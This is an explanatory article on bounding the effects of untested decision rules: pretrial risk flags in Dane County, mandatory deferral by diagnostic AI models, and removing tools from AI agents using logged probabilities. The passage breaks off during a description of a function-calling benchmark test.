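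The trial is still useful because the cases without a sheet show how often people with each number of points commit a violent crime when the judge gets no assessment. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of showing the assessment by comparing cases with and without a sheet at each number of points. This is the effect of a sheet without a flag for people with 0 to 3 points, and of a sheet with a flag for people with 4 or more (the highest total in the data is 6). Raising the threshold to 6 would mean showing sheets without a flag for people with 4 or 5 points, and the trial provides no estimate of that effect.

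### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues starts with a list of candidate rules. For the flag, the candidates are the eight thresholds from 0, which flags everybody, to 7, which flags nobody in the data. The list has to include the existing threshold of 4.

The researchers then choose a class of outcome models. Each model specifies the effect of every kind of sheet at every number of points, including combinations that never occurred. The class contains every model that satisfies a stated assumption, such as that effects change only gradually from one number of points to the next.

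Next, they discard the models that do not fit the data. Because the estimates are noisy, they keep any model that passes through a confidence interval at each of the seven observed numbers of points. They made the intervals wide enough to have at least an 80% chance of all containing the true effects, which requires a confidence level of about 97% for each one. The remaining models roughly agree at the observed numbers of points but can differ widely elsewhere.

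Comparing rules also requires a common scale for crimes and flags. The team counts a flag as a loss of 1 and a new violent crime as a loss of u. A flag counts as a loss because it may lead to detention, which the county has to pay for and which can harm the arrested person's family and community. On this scale, a flag is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a new violent crime by more than 1/u, which is 5 percentage points if u is 20.

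Finally, for each threshold, the researchers find the remaining model under which it performs worst relative to the existing rule. They choose the threshold with the best worst case (the maximin rule). The existing threshold scores zero in this comparison under every model, so the chosen threshold's worst case is never negative.

Suppose that removing the flag from some group could raise its rate of violent crime by at most 4 percentage points under any remaining model. Each removed flag counts as a gain of 1, and each additional violent crime as a loss of u. If u is 10, the worst-case loss per removed flag is 0.4, which is less than the gain, so the flags should be removed. If u is 30, the worst-case loss is 1.2, so the flags should stay. The choice changes at u = 25.

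When comparing two rules, as with two filters, only the cases they treat differently should add uncertainty. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that bounding each rule's results separately and then subtracting can make the range needlessly wide, because it allows a person to have different outcomes under the two rules even when both treat that person identically. The paper's method assumes overlap, so it could not evaluate a new flag in Dane County, but subtracting separate bounds can widen the range there for the same reason.

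Ben-Michael and colleagues call their choice safe because it should do no worse than the existing rule. That depends on the true effects being in the chosen class of models. It also depends on u, so a rule that is safe for a county worried about violent crime may not be safe for the people it detains. The finite sample also adds some error. The paper proves an upper limit on this error, but with 1,891 cases, a u of 7 and 70% confidence, the limit is a loss of more than 2.9 per arrested person, while flagging everybody would mean a loss of only 1 per person. Such limits usually overstate the error, so the theorem doesn't show that the rule is risky, but it gives little reassurance at this sample size.

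Choosing the rule with the best worst case also favours the status quo, because the existing rule's results are known while every alternative is judged by the least favourable model that fits the data. If the method keeps the existing rule, the reason may only be that the data contain too little information about the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the rule their method chooses can be much worse than the best available one, and more data will not necessarily eliminate the difference. They mention minimising the largest possible regret as an alternative.

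### Smooth models and additive models

With no assumption about the missing effects, the method would almost never change anything. Removing a flag gains 1, but in the worst case everyone who lost a flag would commit a violent crime, so the removal would be safe only if u were barely above 1. Adding a flag would never be safe, because it loses 1 and might not prevent any violent crime.

Smoothness rules out such extremes. Let m(x) be the average outcome under some action for cases with characteristics x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two cases. The assumption is that

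|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where L is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Each observed case j then limits the outcome of an unobserved case x:

m(j) − L × d(x, j) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(j) + L × d(x, j).

The bounds on m(x) are the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Suppose the nearest observed case is at distance 2, its outcome is 0.10, and L is 0.03. The unobserved outcome then lies between 0.04 and 0.16. A more distant case can narrow this range. If another observed case at distance 3 has an outcome of 0.02, the unobserved outcome can be at most 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, so the range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.11.

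Additive models assume a different kind of similarity, which is that each risk factor changes the outcome by a fixed amount, whatever the person's other risk factors are. For example, people aged 20 or under who are arrested for a violent offence with another charge pending have 4 points, so they are all flagged. But the records contain unflagged people with only the violent offence, with only the pending charge, and with neither. If their rates of new violent crime are 8%, 5% and 3% respectively, an additive model predicts that people with both risk factors would have a rate of 8 + 5 − 3 = 10% without a flag.

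Additivity gives a single number, 10%, whereas smoothness would give a range. Because every risk factor in the table occurs in some unflagged cases, additivity and unlimited data would determine the unflagged outcome for every combination of factors. But additivity is a much stronger assumption than smoothness. If the combined effect of a violent offence and a pending charge could differ from the sum of their separate effects by up to 4 percentage points in either direction, the 10% would become a range from 6% to 14%. If the interaction could be any size, the records would be consistent with any rate from 0 to 100%.

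Assuming additivity can also make a forecast depend heavily on rare cases. Someone without a current violent offence can reach 4 points only with a pending charge and at least three earlier violent convictions. Few people have that combination, but any additive forecast of a flag's effect on other people without a current violent offence depends on them.

For the release recommendation, an additive model of the two six-level scores could in principle forecast the effect of recommending cash bail more often, because some people with one low score already had that recommendation on account of their other score. The model can't forecast the effect of recommending signature bonds more often. A county that wanted to do so would have to offer them to people with a score of 5 or 6, and no such person ever had that recommendation, so the records contain no data for estimating what a 5 or 6 adds to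 the outcome under it.

### Smoothness bounds for logged decisions

Websites and other automated systems often log their decisions in detail, and engineers use these logs to estimate how a different rule would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the usual methods need overlap. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the new rule's result into two parts. It reweights the logged outcomes for actions that the old rule sometimes took in similar cases, and applies the smoothness bounds above to actions that the old rule never took.

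They also show that each unobserved case can be bounded by comparing it only with the observed cases, which avoids solving a large linear program. Bounds on other unobserved cases can't tighten the result, because the distance from an observed case through another unobserved case is never shorter than the direct distance.

Khan and colleagues tested this on visits to the Yahoo front page in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random from a pool. They took an hour of data with 16,628 visits and discarded some of it to imitate a more restrictive rule. Under that rule, users who scored at most 0.5 on a trait associated with clicking saw only the articles expected to do well. The researchers then tried to estimate how often people would click if the cutoff were lower, so that more users saw the full pool. Because the articles in the full data were chosen at random, they could also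 estimate the true click rate under the lower cutoff.

A model that extrapolated from the restricted data overestimated the click rate. With L set to 1, the smoothness bounds were much narrower than the no-assumption bounds.

| Cutoff under the new rule | Share of data points without overlap | Reduction in width compared with the no-assumption bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
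| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The bounds are narrowest for the smallest change, because the newly affected users are then most similar to users who already saw all the articles. With a cutoff of 0.4, they differ by at most 0.1 on the trait the rule uses.

These reductions sound more useful than they are when the outcome is rare. Suppose similar users click 4% of the time, the distance is 0.05, and L is 1. The click rate for a new user then lies between 0 and 9%. That range is 91% narrower than 0 to 100%, but the rate could still more than double or fall to zero. For a harm that occurs in 2 of every 1,000 chatbot sessions, smoothness would give a useful range only with a far smaller L.

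Khan and colleagues therefore advise analysts to decide what result would justify the new rule and then find the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it, rather than fixing L in advance. In the Yahoo data, a site that wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% could safely lower the cutoff to 0.3 as long as L was no more than 0.5. People can then debate whether L is plausibly that small.

Khan and colleagues also compared their bounds with those from the 2021 version of the Dane County method, using a dataset on yeast proteins. The Dane County bounds were 43% to 58% wider. The comparison is a little unfair, because the extra width comes from a margin for sampling error that Khan and colleagues leave out. They leave confidence intervals for their own bounds to future work.

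### Fewer flags, but no better release rule

For the flag in Dane County, distance is the difference in points. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the smoothness limits from the trial by finding the largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals. This change was 0.016 for sheets without a flag and 0.433 for sheets with one. They multiplied both values by a factor C of at least 1 to allow for sharper changes where there were no data.

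With a C of 3, the effect of a sheet without a flag can change by up to about 5 percentage points for each additional point, so the researchers could learn a fair amount about removing flags from people with 4 or 5 points. The effect of a sheet with a flag can change by up to about 130 percentage points per point, which rules out nothing. The data could therefore support a more lenient rule but had practically no chance of supporting a stricter one.

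When u was 7 or less, the method raised the threshold to at least 6, even with a C of 10. A threshold of 6 would flag only people with the highest observed total, 6 points, and would reduce the number of flags by 95%. For higher values of u, the result depended more on C, and the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 at intermediate values of C.

A u of 7 means one violent crime is as bad as seven flags. Whether this is low depends on what happens after a flag. If most flags lead to weeks in jail, 7 may be reasonable, but if judges mostly ignore them, a violent crime is surely worse than seven flags. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the choice of value to policymakers and the affected communities. The 2021 draft put the turning point at 11, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

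The number of flags can fall this much because showing the assessment had no meaningful effect on violent crime, except among people with 6 points. One explanation the paper considers is that the judge's decisions did not change. People with 4 or 5 points may well be dangerous, but flagging them apparently did little to prevent violent crime in this courtroom.

Another judge might follow the recommendations more closely, in which case removing flags could matter. Even the same judge might react differently to the new rule. The judge may pay more attention to a flag that appears a twentieth as often, and may be falsely reassured by a sheet without one when the person has a long record. Assuming smoothness in the number of points accounts for such reactions only if they stay within the limit. There were also only 109 violent crimes, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of the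 seven point totals and two groups.

The researchers had less success outside the flag, and found no change to the release recommendation that they could support with confidence. They attribute these weaker results partly to the structure of the rules, which leaves some effects unidentified, and partly to the small number of people with rare combinations of risk factors. The results are not evidence that the county's release rule is a good one.

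### Where the smoothness limit comes from

The limit of 0.016 comes from only three comparisons, between consecutive scores from 0 to 3 points. The limit of 0.433 comes from two, and the larger change involves people with 6 points, who make up only about 5% of those flagged. A group that small can produce a large jump by chance. Here the large jump made the method more cautious, because a higher limit allows more models. If the estimates had happened to be similar, the method would have been less cautious.

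Data can show that a proposed value of L is too low. If two groups of observed cases are 1 unit apart and their true average outcomes differ by 0.05, L must be at least 0.05. Khan and colleagues show this with the yeast data, for which they knew the correct answer. With 1,000 records, an L of 2 was compatible with the fitted model in every simulated sample. With 10,000 records, it was compatible in only about 11% of samples, and the bounds contained the true value, give or take 0.01, less than 10% of the time. An L of 5 was compatible in every sample, and its bounds contained the true value 98% of the time. But an L of 5 is a very weak assumption, because one case's average outcome then places no limit on that of another case that differs by 0.2 on a single trait measured from 0 to 1.

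The data cannot show that a limit is high enough. Suppose that withholding a flag is harmless up to 3 points and very harmful from 4 points on. The Dane County records would look the same without that harm, because nobody with 4 points ever had a sheet without a flag. The outcome may be less smooth where there is no data, and Khan and colleagues conclude that choosing any L above the minimum requires a subjective judgement about the problem. Choosing the factor C in the Dane County study also requires such a judgement. Trying values from 1 to 10 shows how much the results depend on C, but not which value is right.

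Measuring distance in points is another assumption. A 25-year-old arrested for assault with a pending charge and an old conviction has 4 points, as does a 25-year-old arrested for theft with a pending charge and three convictions for violence. The distance between them is zero, but a judge may respond to them very differently. Using all the risk factors separately would avoid this, but most people would then be far from anyone comparable, and the bounds would widen. A chatbot filter would need a measure of distance between texts, and changing a single word can make a harmless request dangerous.

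Some variation in the rule would help more than a better argument for a particular limit. If courts used different thresholds, people with the same points would be flagged in only some of them. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) applies the same worst-case approach to data with several cutoffs, and its guarantee still holds only under the assumption that narrows the range. Randomising the rule would allow weaker assumptions. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), for example, starts from experiments in which everyone has an even chance of either treatment. Dane County could randomise much less than that, by withholding the flag from a random tenth of people with exactly 4 points. This would directly measure the flag's effect on them, which now has to be inferred using the smoothness limit.

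## Requiring a diagnostic model to leave some cases to doctors

The Dane County trial could not directly measure the effect of removing a flag, because the judge in its control group saw no assessment. An earlier trial is more useful when a restriction returns people to the conditions of the trial's control group. Suppose radiologists use a model that reads chest X-rays and suggests a diagnosis. A regulator wants the model to leave patients with earlier lung surgery to the radiologist, because their X-rays are hard to interpret. Computer scientists call this deferral. If the developer once ran a randomised trial in which only some hospitals had the model, radiologists at the other hospitals diagnosed these patients unaided, as they would under the restriction.

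One could predict the rule's effect by combining the results for surgery patients at hospitals without the model with the results for all other patients at hospitals with it, but only by assuming that doctors would behave the same way under the rule. A doctor who sees that the model has deferred may act differently from one who has no model. Doctors may also become more or less likely to follow the model's remaining suggestions once it stops giving them for the hard cases.

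### Why identical predictions can have different effects

Nercessian and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, assume that a prediction has the same effect whichever model produced it, so that they can reuse data from one model's trial in the trial of its successor. They assume that doctors follow the recommendations and that patients with the same prediction always receive the same treatment. Under these assumptions, patients outside the surgery group would do exactly as well under the new rule as they did in the old trial.

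*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) argues that outcomes also depend on how much doctors trust the model. Suppose a trial tested alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alarm sounded for every patient in half of the hospitals and for no patients in the other half. The trial would cover every kind of patient both with and without an alarm, so it would be enough to evaluate every possible alarm system if an alarm had the same effect whatever system raised it. But doctors would soon ignore an alarm that always sounds, so the trial would reveal very little about the effect of an accurate one.

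Chen and Oberst therefore let a patient's outcome depend on the patient's characteristics, the model's output and a single measure of the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy. They assume that for a given output, better performance never makes the outcome worse. In one example, which is close to a restriction, a hospital raises the risk score at which the alarm sounds, so fewer patients trigger it. Those who still trigger it would also have done so in the trial, and for the others the trial provides data on outcomes without an alarm. If the higher threshold makes the alarm more reliable, the trial results give a lower limit on how well patients would do. Lowering the threshold is harder to evaluate, because it adds alarms for patients who never had one in the trial.

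### Four assumptions

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework in two ways. It uses each patient's true diagnosis, which the hospital may record only later, to check whether a new model would have been right about the patients in the old trial. It also measures performance separately for each kind of patient, because doctors learn where a model is reliable.

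Let z be a patient's true diagnosis, ẑ the model's prediction and m the model's performance on patients of that kind. Y(ẑ, m) is the outcome the patient would have if a model with performance m predicted ẑ, and higher values are better.

Correct predictions do no harm. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual correctness:

Y(z, m) ≥ Y(ẑ, m′) for every ẑ ≠ z and all values of m and m′.

A correct prediction from a poor model must therefore lead to an outcome at least as good as a wrong prediction from an excellent model. The assumption fails if doctors act on the opposite of the model's prediction, or if a correct diagnosis leads to treatment worse than the disease.

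Trust rises with performance. Doctors follow a better model more often, which helps patients when the prediction is right and harms them when it is wrong. If m < m′, then

Y(z, m) ≤ Y(z, m′), and Y(ẑ, m) ≥ Y(ẑ, m′) for every ẑ ≠ z.

Chen and Oberst assumed that better performance helps even when the prediction is wrong. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption unlikely to hold outside a few settings.

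A neutral prediction, written ẑ₀, has the same effect as having no model:

Y(ẑ₀, m) = Y(ẑ₀, m′) for all values of m and m′.

If doctors ignore the model when it defers a case to them, its performance makes no difference to those patients, and the control group can be treated as a group whose model always defers.

Finally, the outcome Y lies between a known minimum and a known maximum. As with the no-assumption bounds, these two values serve as the limits wherever nothing else restricts Y.

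### The bounds for a single patient

Zhang and colleagues explain the calculation with a patient who has pneumonia. The trial included three models, whose precision (the share of their positive diagnoses that are correct) is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for patients like this one. An untried model with a precision of 0.7 diagnoses pneumonia, as do the two most precise models from the trial. The model with a precision of 0.1 diagnoses bronchitis.

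The untried model is right, but doctors trust it less than the 0.8 model, which made the same prediction. The patient would therefore do no better with the untried model than with the 0.8 model. The 0.9 model also gives an upper limit on how well the patient would do with the untried model, but a looser one.

For the lower limit, the best comparison would be a model that also diagnosed pneumonia and had a precision of 0.7 or less. The trial had no such model, so Zhang and colleagues use counterfactual correctness, which says that the patient would do at least as well with a correct diagnosis as with the wrong one from the 0.1 model. Suppose 80% of such patients survived with the 0.1 model and 92% with the 0.8 model. Survival with the untried model would then be between 80% and 92%. Without the 0.1 model, the lower limit would be zero.

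If the patient had bronchitis instead, the limits would switch. The result with the 0.8 model would become the lower limit, because the untried model would also be wrong but doctors would trust it less, which would protect the patient. The result with the 0.1 model, now the only correct model, would become the upper limit.

Repeating this for every patient and averaging the results gives the bounds for the whole population. Patients for whom the new model defers do not widen the bounds, because their outcomes can be estimated from similar patients in the control group.

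Chen and Oberst prove that their bounds are sharp. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this for theirs, because the trial records each patient's outcome under only one model. Suppose two models both make the wrong prediction, and 75% of patients survive with each. If the survivors are not all the same patients, more than 75% must survive with a correct prediction, but the trial cannot show how many more.

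### Applying the framework to mandatory deferral

Neither paper analyses mandatory deferral, so the application below goes beyond both, and its numbers are invented. Of every 1,000 patients in the trial, 200 have had lung surgery. Of these 200, 140 do well in hospitals with the model, compared with 150 in hospitals without it. The model diagnoses 720 of the other 800 patients correctly, and 684 of them do well. It misdiagnoses the remaining 80, and 48 of them do well. In total, 872 of every 1,000 patients do well with the unrestricted model.

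Based on the control group, 150 of the 200 surgery patients would do well under the rule. This prediction doesn't require assuming that giving no suggestion is better than giving a wrong one, because the trial measured how these patients fare when doctors work alone.

The other 800 patients get the same predictions as before, so their outcomes can change only if doctors' trust in the model changes. The model is right about 90% of these patients. If it was right about only 120 of the 200 surgery patients, its overall accuracy rises from 84% to 90% when it stops diagnosing them. Doctors who judge the model by its overall record may then trust it more, but those who judge it separately for each kind of patient have no reason to change their behaviour.

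| Assumption about the other 800 patients | Patients per 1,000 who do well under the rule | Change from the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 to 950 | −722 to +78 |
| Trust stays the same | 882 | +10 |
| Trust rises, which never harms anyone | 882 to 950 | +10 to +78 |
| Trust rises, which helps when the model is right and harms when it is wrong | 834 to 918 | −38 to +46 |

The range in the last row comes from two groups of patients: 36 who did badly despite a correct diagnosis and might now do well, and 48 who did well despite a wrong diagnosis and might now do badly. Because of these two groups, the same trial no longer shows whether the rule helps or harms patients overall.

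How the regulator writes the rule affects which row is most plausible. Doctors can easily recognise patients with earlier lung surgery, so excluding them need not change anyone's view of the model's other predictions. If the rule instead withheld predictions made with low confidence, the accuracy of the remaining predictions would rise within every group of patients, and trust in the model would probably rise too.

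Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which patients the rule should cover. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst assumed that the sickest patients would benefit little from an alarm because doctors were already watching them. By the paper's formulas, a model that is right about 62.5% of patients leads to 48% survival, while one that is right about 47.5% leads to 71%, because its alarms go to patients who benefit more from them. A regulator who withheld a model's predictions where it was least accurate could therefore remove some of the most useful ones.

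### Whether doctors treat deferral as neutral

In the illustration, the gain of 10 patients depends on doctors handling deferred cases as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians and found it false. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians missed more conditions and undertreated more patients than they did without AI. One explanation given in the study is that they took the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition.

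The harm appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before. Experience with AI may not be the reason, because the clinicians who had it were also more likely to be male, older and physicians. The AI in this study could also withhold some predictions about a patient while giving others, which makes an omission easy to misread. A rule that withheld all predictions for surgery patients might cause less confusion, since doctors would know that the omission had nothing to do with what was on the X-ray.

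Deferral can also help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used data from wildlife conservation and varied what people were told when an AI system deferred to them. They were significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. So the effect of a deferral rule may depend on the message shown with each deferred case, which the regulation might not mention.

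In the illustration, the gain disappears if deferral makes 10 of the 200 surgery patients (5 percentage points) do worse than they would have with no model. An analyst can also drop the neutrality assumption, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for any assumption that fails, and use the minimum and maximum outcomes instead. The change then lies between −140 and +60 per 1,000 patients, even if trust stays the same.

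### Tests that can disprove an assumption

Counterfactual correctness and the trust assumption are both forms of monotone response, but here data from a trial with several models can contradict them. Both papers propose falsification tests that compare average outcomes between groups in the trial.

An analyst can test counterfactual correctness on patients for whom one model was right and another wrong. The assumption is false if outcomes are worse in the hospitals with the correct model. The analyst can test the trust assumption on patients for whom two models made the same prediction. Outcomes with the better-performing model should be no worse when that prediction was correct and no better when it was wrong. The analyst can test neutrality on patients for whom both models deferred, or for whom one hospital's model deferred and the other hospital had no model. Average outcomes should be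 equal across the hospitals being compared.

Passing the tests does not prove the assumptions, partly because the assumptions apply to every patient and the tests only compare averages. Suppose a correct prediction helps 50 patients and harms 30. The average improves, so the test detects no violation, although the assumption is false for 30 people. An assumption can also hold for the models in the trial but not for a later one. In a small trial, random variation can hide a violation.

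These assumptions most need testing for mandatory deferral, but that is where the tests are least useful. If the old model made a suggestion for every patient, no doctor in the trial ever saw it defer, so the trial cannot test neutrality. A trial that included only one model also cannot test the trust assumption. The analyst can still test counterfactual correctness by checking whether patients with a correct prediction did at least as well as similar patients in the control group. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models with different performance in a trial. To help evaluate a future deferral rule, at least one of those models should sometimes defer.

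### Results with simulated judges

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on data from the Dane County trial, using the defendants' real characteristics and risk scores but simulated decisions and outcomes. In the simulation, a model alerts the judge to defendants who are likely to miss a court date. An alert makes the judge more likely to require bail, and the effect grows with the model's precision. The outcome is 1 if the judge releases the defendant without bail and the defendant returns to court, and 0 if the judge requires bail and the defendant still fails to appear.

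The first two experiments start from a simulated trial that compares no alerts with alerts for risk scores above 3. The other three replace the trial with data from before the court used any model, which serve as a control group.

| New model | Bounds | True value | Width | Width with Chen and Oberst's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for scores above 1, after a trial | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
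| Alerts based on a new risk score, after a trial | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Alerts for scores above 3, no trial | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Alerts for scores above 1, no trial | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |
| Alerts for scores above 3, no trial, some true labels missing | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.204 | 0.281 |

The bounds contained the true value in every experiment, and in all 100 repetitions of the first one. In the experiments without a trial, the width of the older method's bounds equals the share of people whose treatment changes, as it does for a chatbot filter. That share is 28.1% of defendants when scores above 3 trigger alerts and 80.2% when scores above 1 do. Counterfactual correctness roughly halves the width because it replaces one of the two extreme values for each new alert. The outcome without an alert becomes the lower limit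 if the alert is correct and the upper limit if it is wrong.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions are approximately true, but they are not evidence that real judges or doctors behave as the method assumes. The simulated judges decide exactly as they would without a model when there is no alert, so neutrality holds by construction. All five experiments also add alerts that the earlier data lacked. Mandatory deferral instead removes predictions, so the data should have fewer gaps, but the result depends more on neutrality.

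### Predictions without a randomised trial

Often no trial has been run, and the only data are records of ordinary use, in which doctors decided when to consult the model. An analyst can compare surgery patients diagnosed with and without it, but the two groups may differ in ways the records do not show, a problem called hidden confounding. For example, doctors might consult the model when an X-ray looks unusual, and those patients may be sicker. Hidden confounding also weakens the falsification tests, because a difference between groups may come from the mix of patients rather than from a false assumption.

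Ordinary records may also lack the true diagnosis for many patients. Zhang and colleagues show that their bounds remain valid, though wider, if the chance of a missing diagnosis depends only on recorded characteristics. In the last simulated experiment, this condition did not hold. The width of the bounds rose from 0.140 to 0.204. They still contained the true value, but they may not with other data.

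Sensitivity bounds show how much hidden confounding could matter. Guerdan and colleagues use a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. It limits how far unrecorded factors can shift the odds of a decision, such as a doctor working without the diagnostic model, from the odds based on recorded factors alone. The ratio of the two odds must lie between 1/Λ and Λ, where Λ is at least 1 and a value of 1 means no hidden confounding. If doctors work without the diagnostic model for half of the patients with a given record, a Λ of 1.5 means that the true chance of a doctor doing so for any one of those patients is between 40% and 60%.

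Suppose that among surgery patients with similar records, a share s of those diagnosed without the model do well. If the model-assisted patients had also been diagnosed without it, their rates of good and bad outcomes could each have differed from the unassisted patients' rates by at most a factor of Λ. The share of model-assisted patients who would have done well without the model is therefore at least the larger of s/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − s), and at most the smaller of Λs and 1 − (1 − s)/Λ.

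Suppose 75% of patients do well without the model and 70% do well with it, as in the invented trial. The table shows the effect of removing the model from 100 patients who now have it, if deferral is neutral.

| Λ | Share who would do well without the model | Change in the number who do well, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | +5 |
| 1.2 | 70% to 79% | 0 to +9 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% to 83% | −7.5 to +13 |
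| 2 | 50% to 87.5% | −20 to +17.5 |
| No limit | 0 to 100% | −70 to +30 |

A randomised trial would justify the first row, apart from sampling error. With ordinary records, the rule might do no good once Λ reaches 1.2. In the example above, that corresponds to a true chance between about 45% and 55%, which is a small amount of hidden confounding for a decision that doctors make after looking at an X-ray. Λ can't be determined from the records, so someone who knows how doctors use the model has to judge whether 1.2 is too low.

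A larger difference between policies can be detectable despite some confounding. Guerdan and colleagues applied the marginal sensitivity model to about 48,000 synthetic records based on real patients whom doctors had considered for a programme of extra care. They compared the doctors' decisions, which drew on a risk score, with following the algorithm alone. In every group they examined except White patients under 65, the bounds implied that the algorithm alone would have a higher error rate among the patients it turned away than the doctors had among theirs.

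The marginal sensitivity model still requires overlap, so doctors must have diagnosed some surgery patients without the diagnostic model. If they used it for everyone, the only patients diagnosed without it are those from before the hospital adopted it. Using them as a control group assumes that nothing else important changed in the meantime, including the X-ray machines, the staff and the kinds of patients who came in.

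## Taking a tool away from an AI agent

An AI agent's tools are the programs it can call, for example to search files, send emails or change records. A developer who worries about one of these tools can remove it. Suppose an office agent can either send emails itself or save them as drafts for a person to check. The developer is considering removing the sending tool, but nobody has run the agent without it.

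An agent that lacks a tool usually carries on with the tools it still has, whereas a diagnostic model that defers a case leaves it to a doctor. It may be possible to estimate from the logs how well the remaining tools work. If the agent otherwise behaves as before, this can narrow the bounds a great deal, sometimes to a single number. The logs are much less useful if the agent plans the whole task differently without the tool.

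### Logged tool choices and their probabilities

At each decision in a task, the agent faces a context z, which includes the request, the steps so far and the list of available tools. It makes a call a, and the log records the outcome. Many agents choose partly at random, so the same context can lead to different calls. The probability that the agent makes call a in context z is μ(a | z). If the log includes this probability, an analyst can estimate how a different policy would have done by keeping only the decisions where the logged call matches the new policy's choice and weighting each outcome by 1/μ(a | z).

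Suppose that in one kind of task the agent sends the email with probability 0.8 and saves a draft with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 such tasks, about 200 end with a draft. Only chance determined which ones, so they are a fair sample of all 1,000, and each counts five times. If 4 of the 200 drafts led to harm, the estimate for an agent that can only save drafts is 20 harmful tasks per 1,000.

The logs can satisfy overlap for individual tool calls even though the restriction is untested. Overlap fails only in contexts where the agent always sent the email. The estimate also assumes that a draft leads to the same result whether or not the agent could have sent the email.

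Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that ordinary use of AI systems continually produces small experiments of this kind, because the systems choose partly at random. But companies often don't record the probabilities. Many systems draw a choice from a distribution without calculating how likely it was, and the calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many options. It is easier for an agent with a dozen tools. Some providers of language models return the probability of each piece of text the model produces. If the provider doesn't, the analyst can estimate the probabilities by saving the context, running the same version of the model on it several more times and counting how often it makes each call.

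Rerunning the model is also safer when an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. The analyst needs the probability of the email call from before the agent began to write its reasoning. Once the agent has written that it will send the email, the probability of the call is close to 1.

### Differences between two tool policies

Sometimes the developer wants to compare two policies that both differ from the one that produced the logs. Suppose the agent's next version will include a new payments tool, and the developer has to decide whether to let it send emails. The new version would use the payments tool in the same 100 of every 1,000 tasks with or without email. Since the logs contain no payments, the harm rate of either variant is uncertain by 10 percentage points. But those 100 tasks would turn out the same in both variants, so their effect on the harm rate cancels out when the developer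 subtracts one rate from the other.

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, states the general condition. Let d(a | z) be the probability that one policy makes call a in context z, minus the probability that the other does. The difference between the two policies' average outcomes is point-identified exactly when d is zero for every call that the logged agent never made. Otherwise, the sharp bounds on the difference have width

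W = (highest outcome − lowest outcome) × average of Σ |d(a | z)|,

where the sum covers only the calls that never occur in the logs.

In the illustration, suppose the two variants choose differently in 50 of every 1,000 tasks, where one sends an email and the other saves a draft. If harm followed 6% of the logged emails and 2% of the logged drafts in such tasks, removing email prevents 2 harmful tasks per 1,000. Now suppose the logged agent never saved a draft in 10 of the 50 tasks. Those 10 drafts could all be harmless or all be harmful, so removing email could change the number of harmful tasks per 1,000 by anywhere from −2.2 to +7.8. This range is 10 wide because each untested draft adds 1 to the width. A task for which the logs contain neither the email nor the draft adds 2.

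For a chatbot filter, every session that two filters treat differently widens the bounds on the predicted effect. Tool logs can give narrower bounds because a disagreement adds no width if both calls appear in the logs for similar tasks. An analyst with a believable measure of distance between tasks could use smoothness bounds to reduce the remaining width.

Li also proposes a way to avoid untested choices. The new policy applies only where it agrees with the old one or where the logs contain both policies' choices. The old policy applies everywhere else. For the office agent, this would mean removing email only in the kinds of task where the agent has sometimes saved drafts. The developer could then estimate the effect of the change, but the agent would keep email in the tasks where it has always used it, and any danger from email in those tasks would remain.

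### Li's test on public data

Li first tested the estimates on eleven simulated office tools, which read documents, close support tickets and give customers discounts. The logging program usually made the cheapest permitted call, but 30% of the time it chose at random from the permitted options, including doing nothing. With five options, the cheapest had a probability of 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. Li could reset the simulation and run any policy in it, and so could compare the estimates with the true results.

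The recorded probabilities often helped. In an environment that had changed since the training data, a model that only predicted outcomes was off by 0.095 on average, on a scale where a successful task earns 1 before costs. Using the probabilities to correct the model's errors reduced this to 0.023. In another setting with a simpler model, though, the correction increased the error from 0.014 to 0.027. When three of the tools never appeared in the log, no method could identify the value of policies that relied on them.

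For the second test, Li used 1,930 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models choose the right function for a request. A correct call scored 1, a wrong call −1 and no call 0. The right answers were known, but Li imitated a log by revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen call per request. Li ran the test 15 times, using five divisions of the data in each of three settings.

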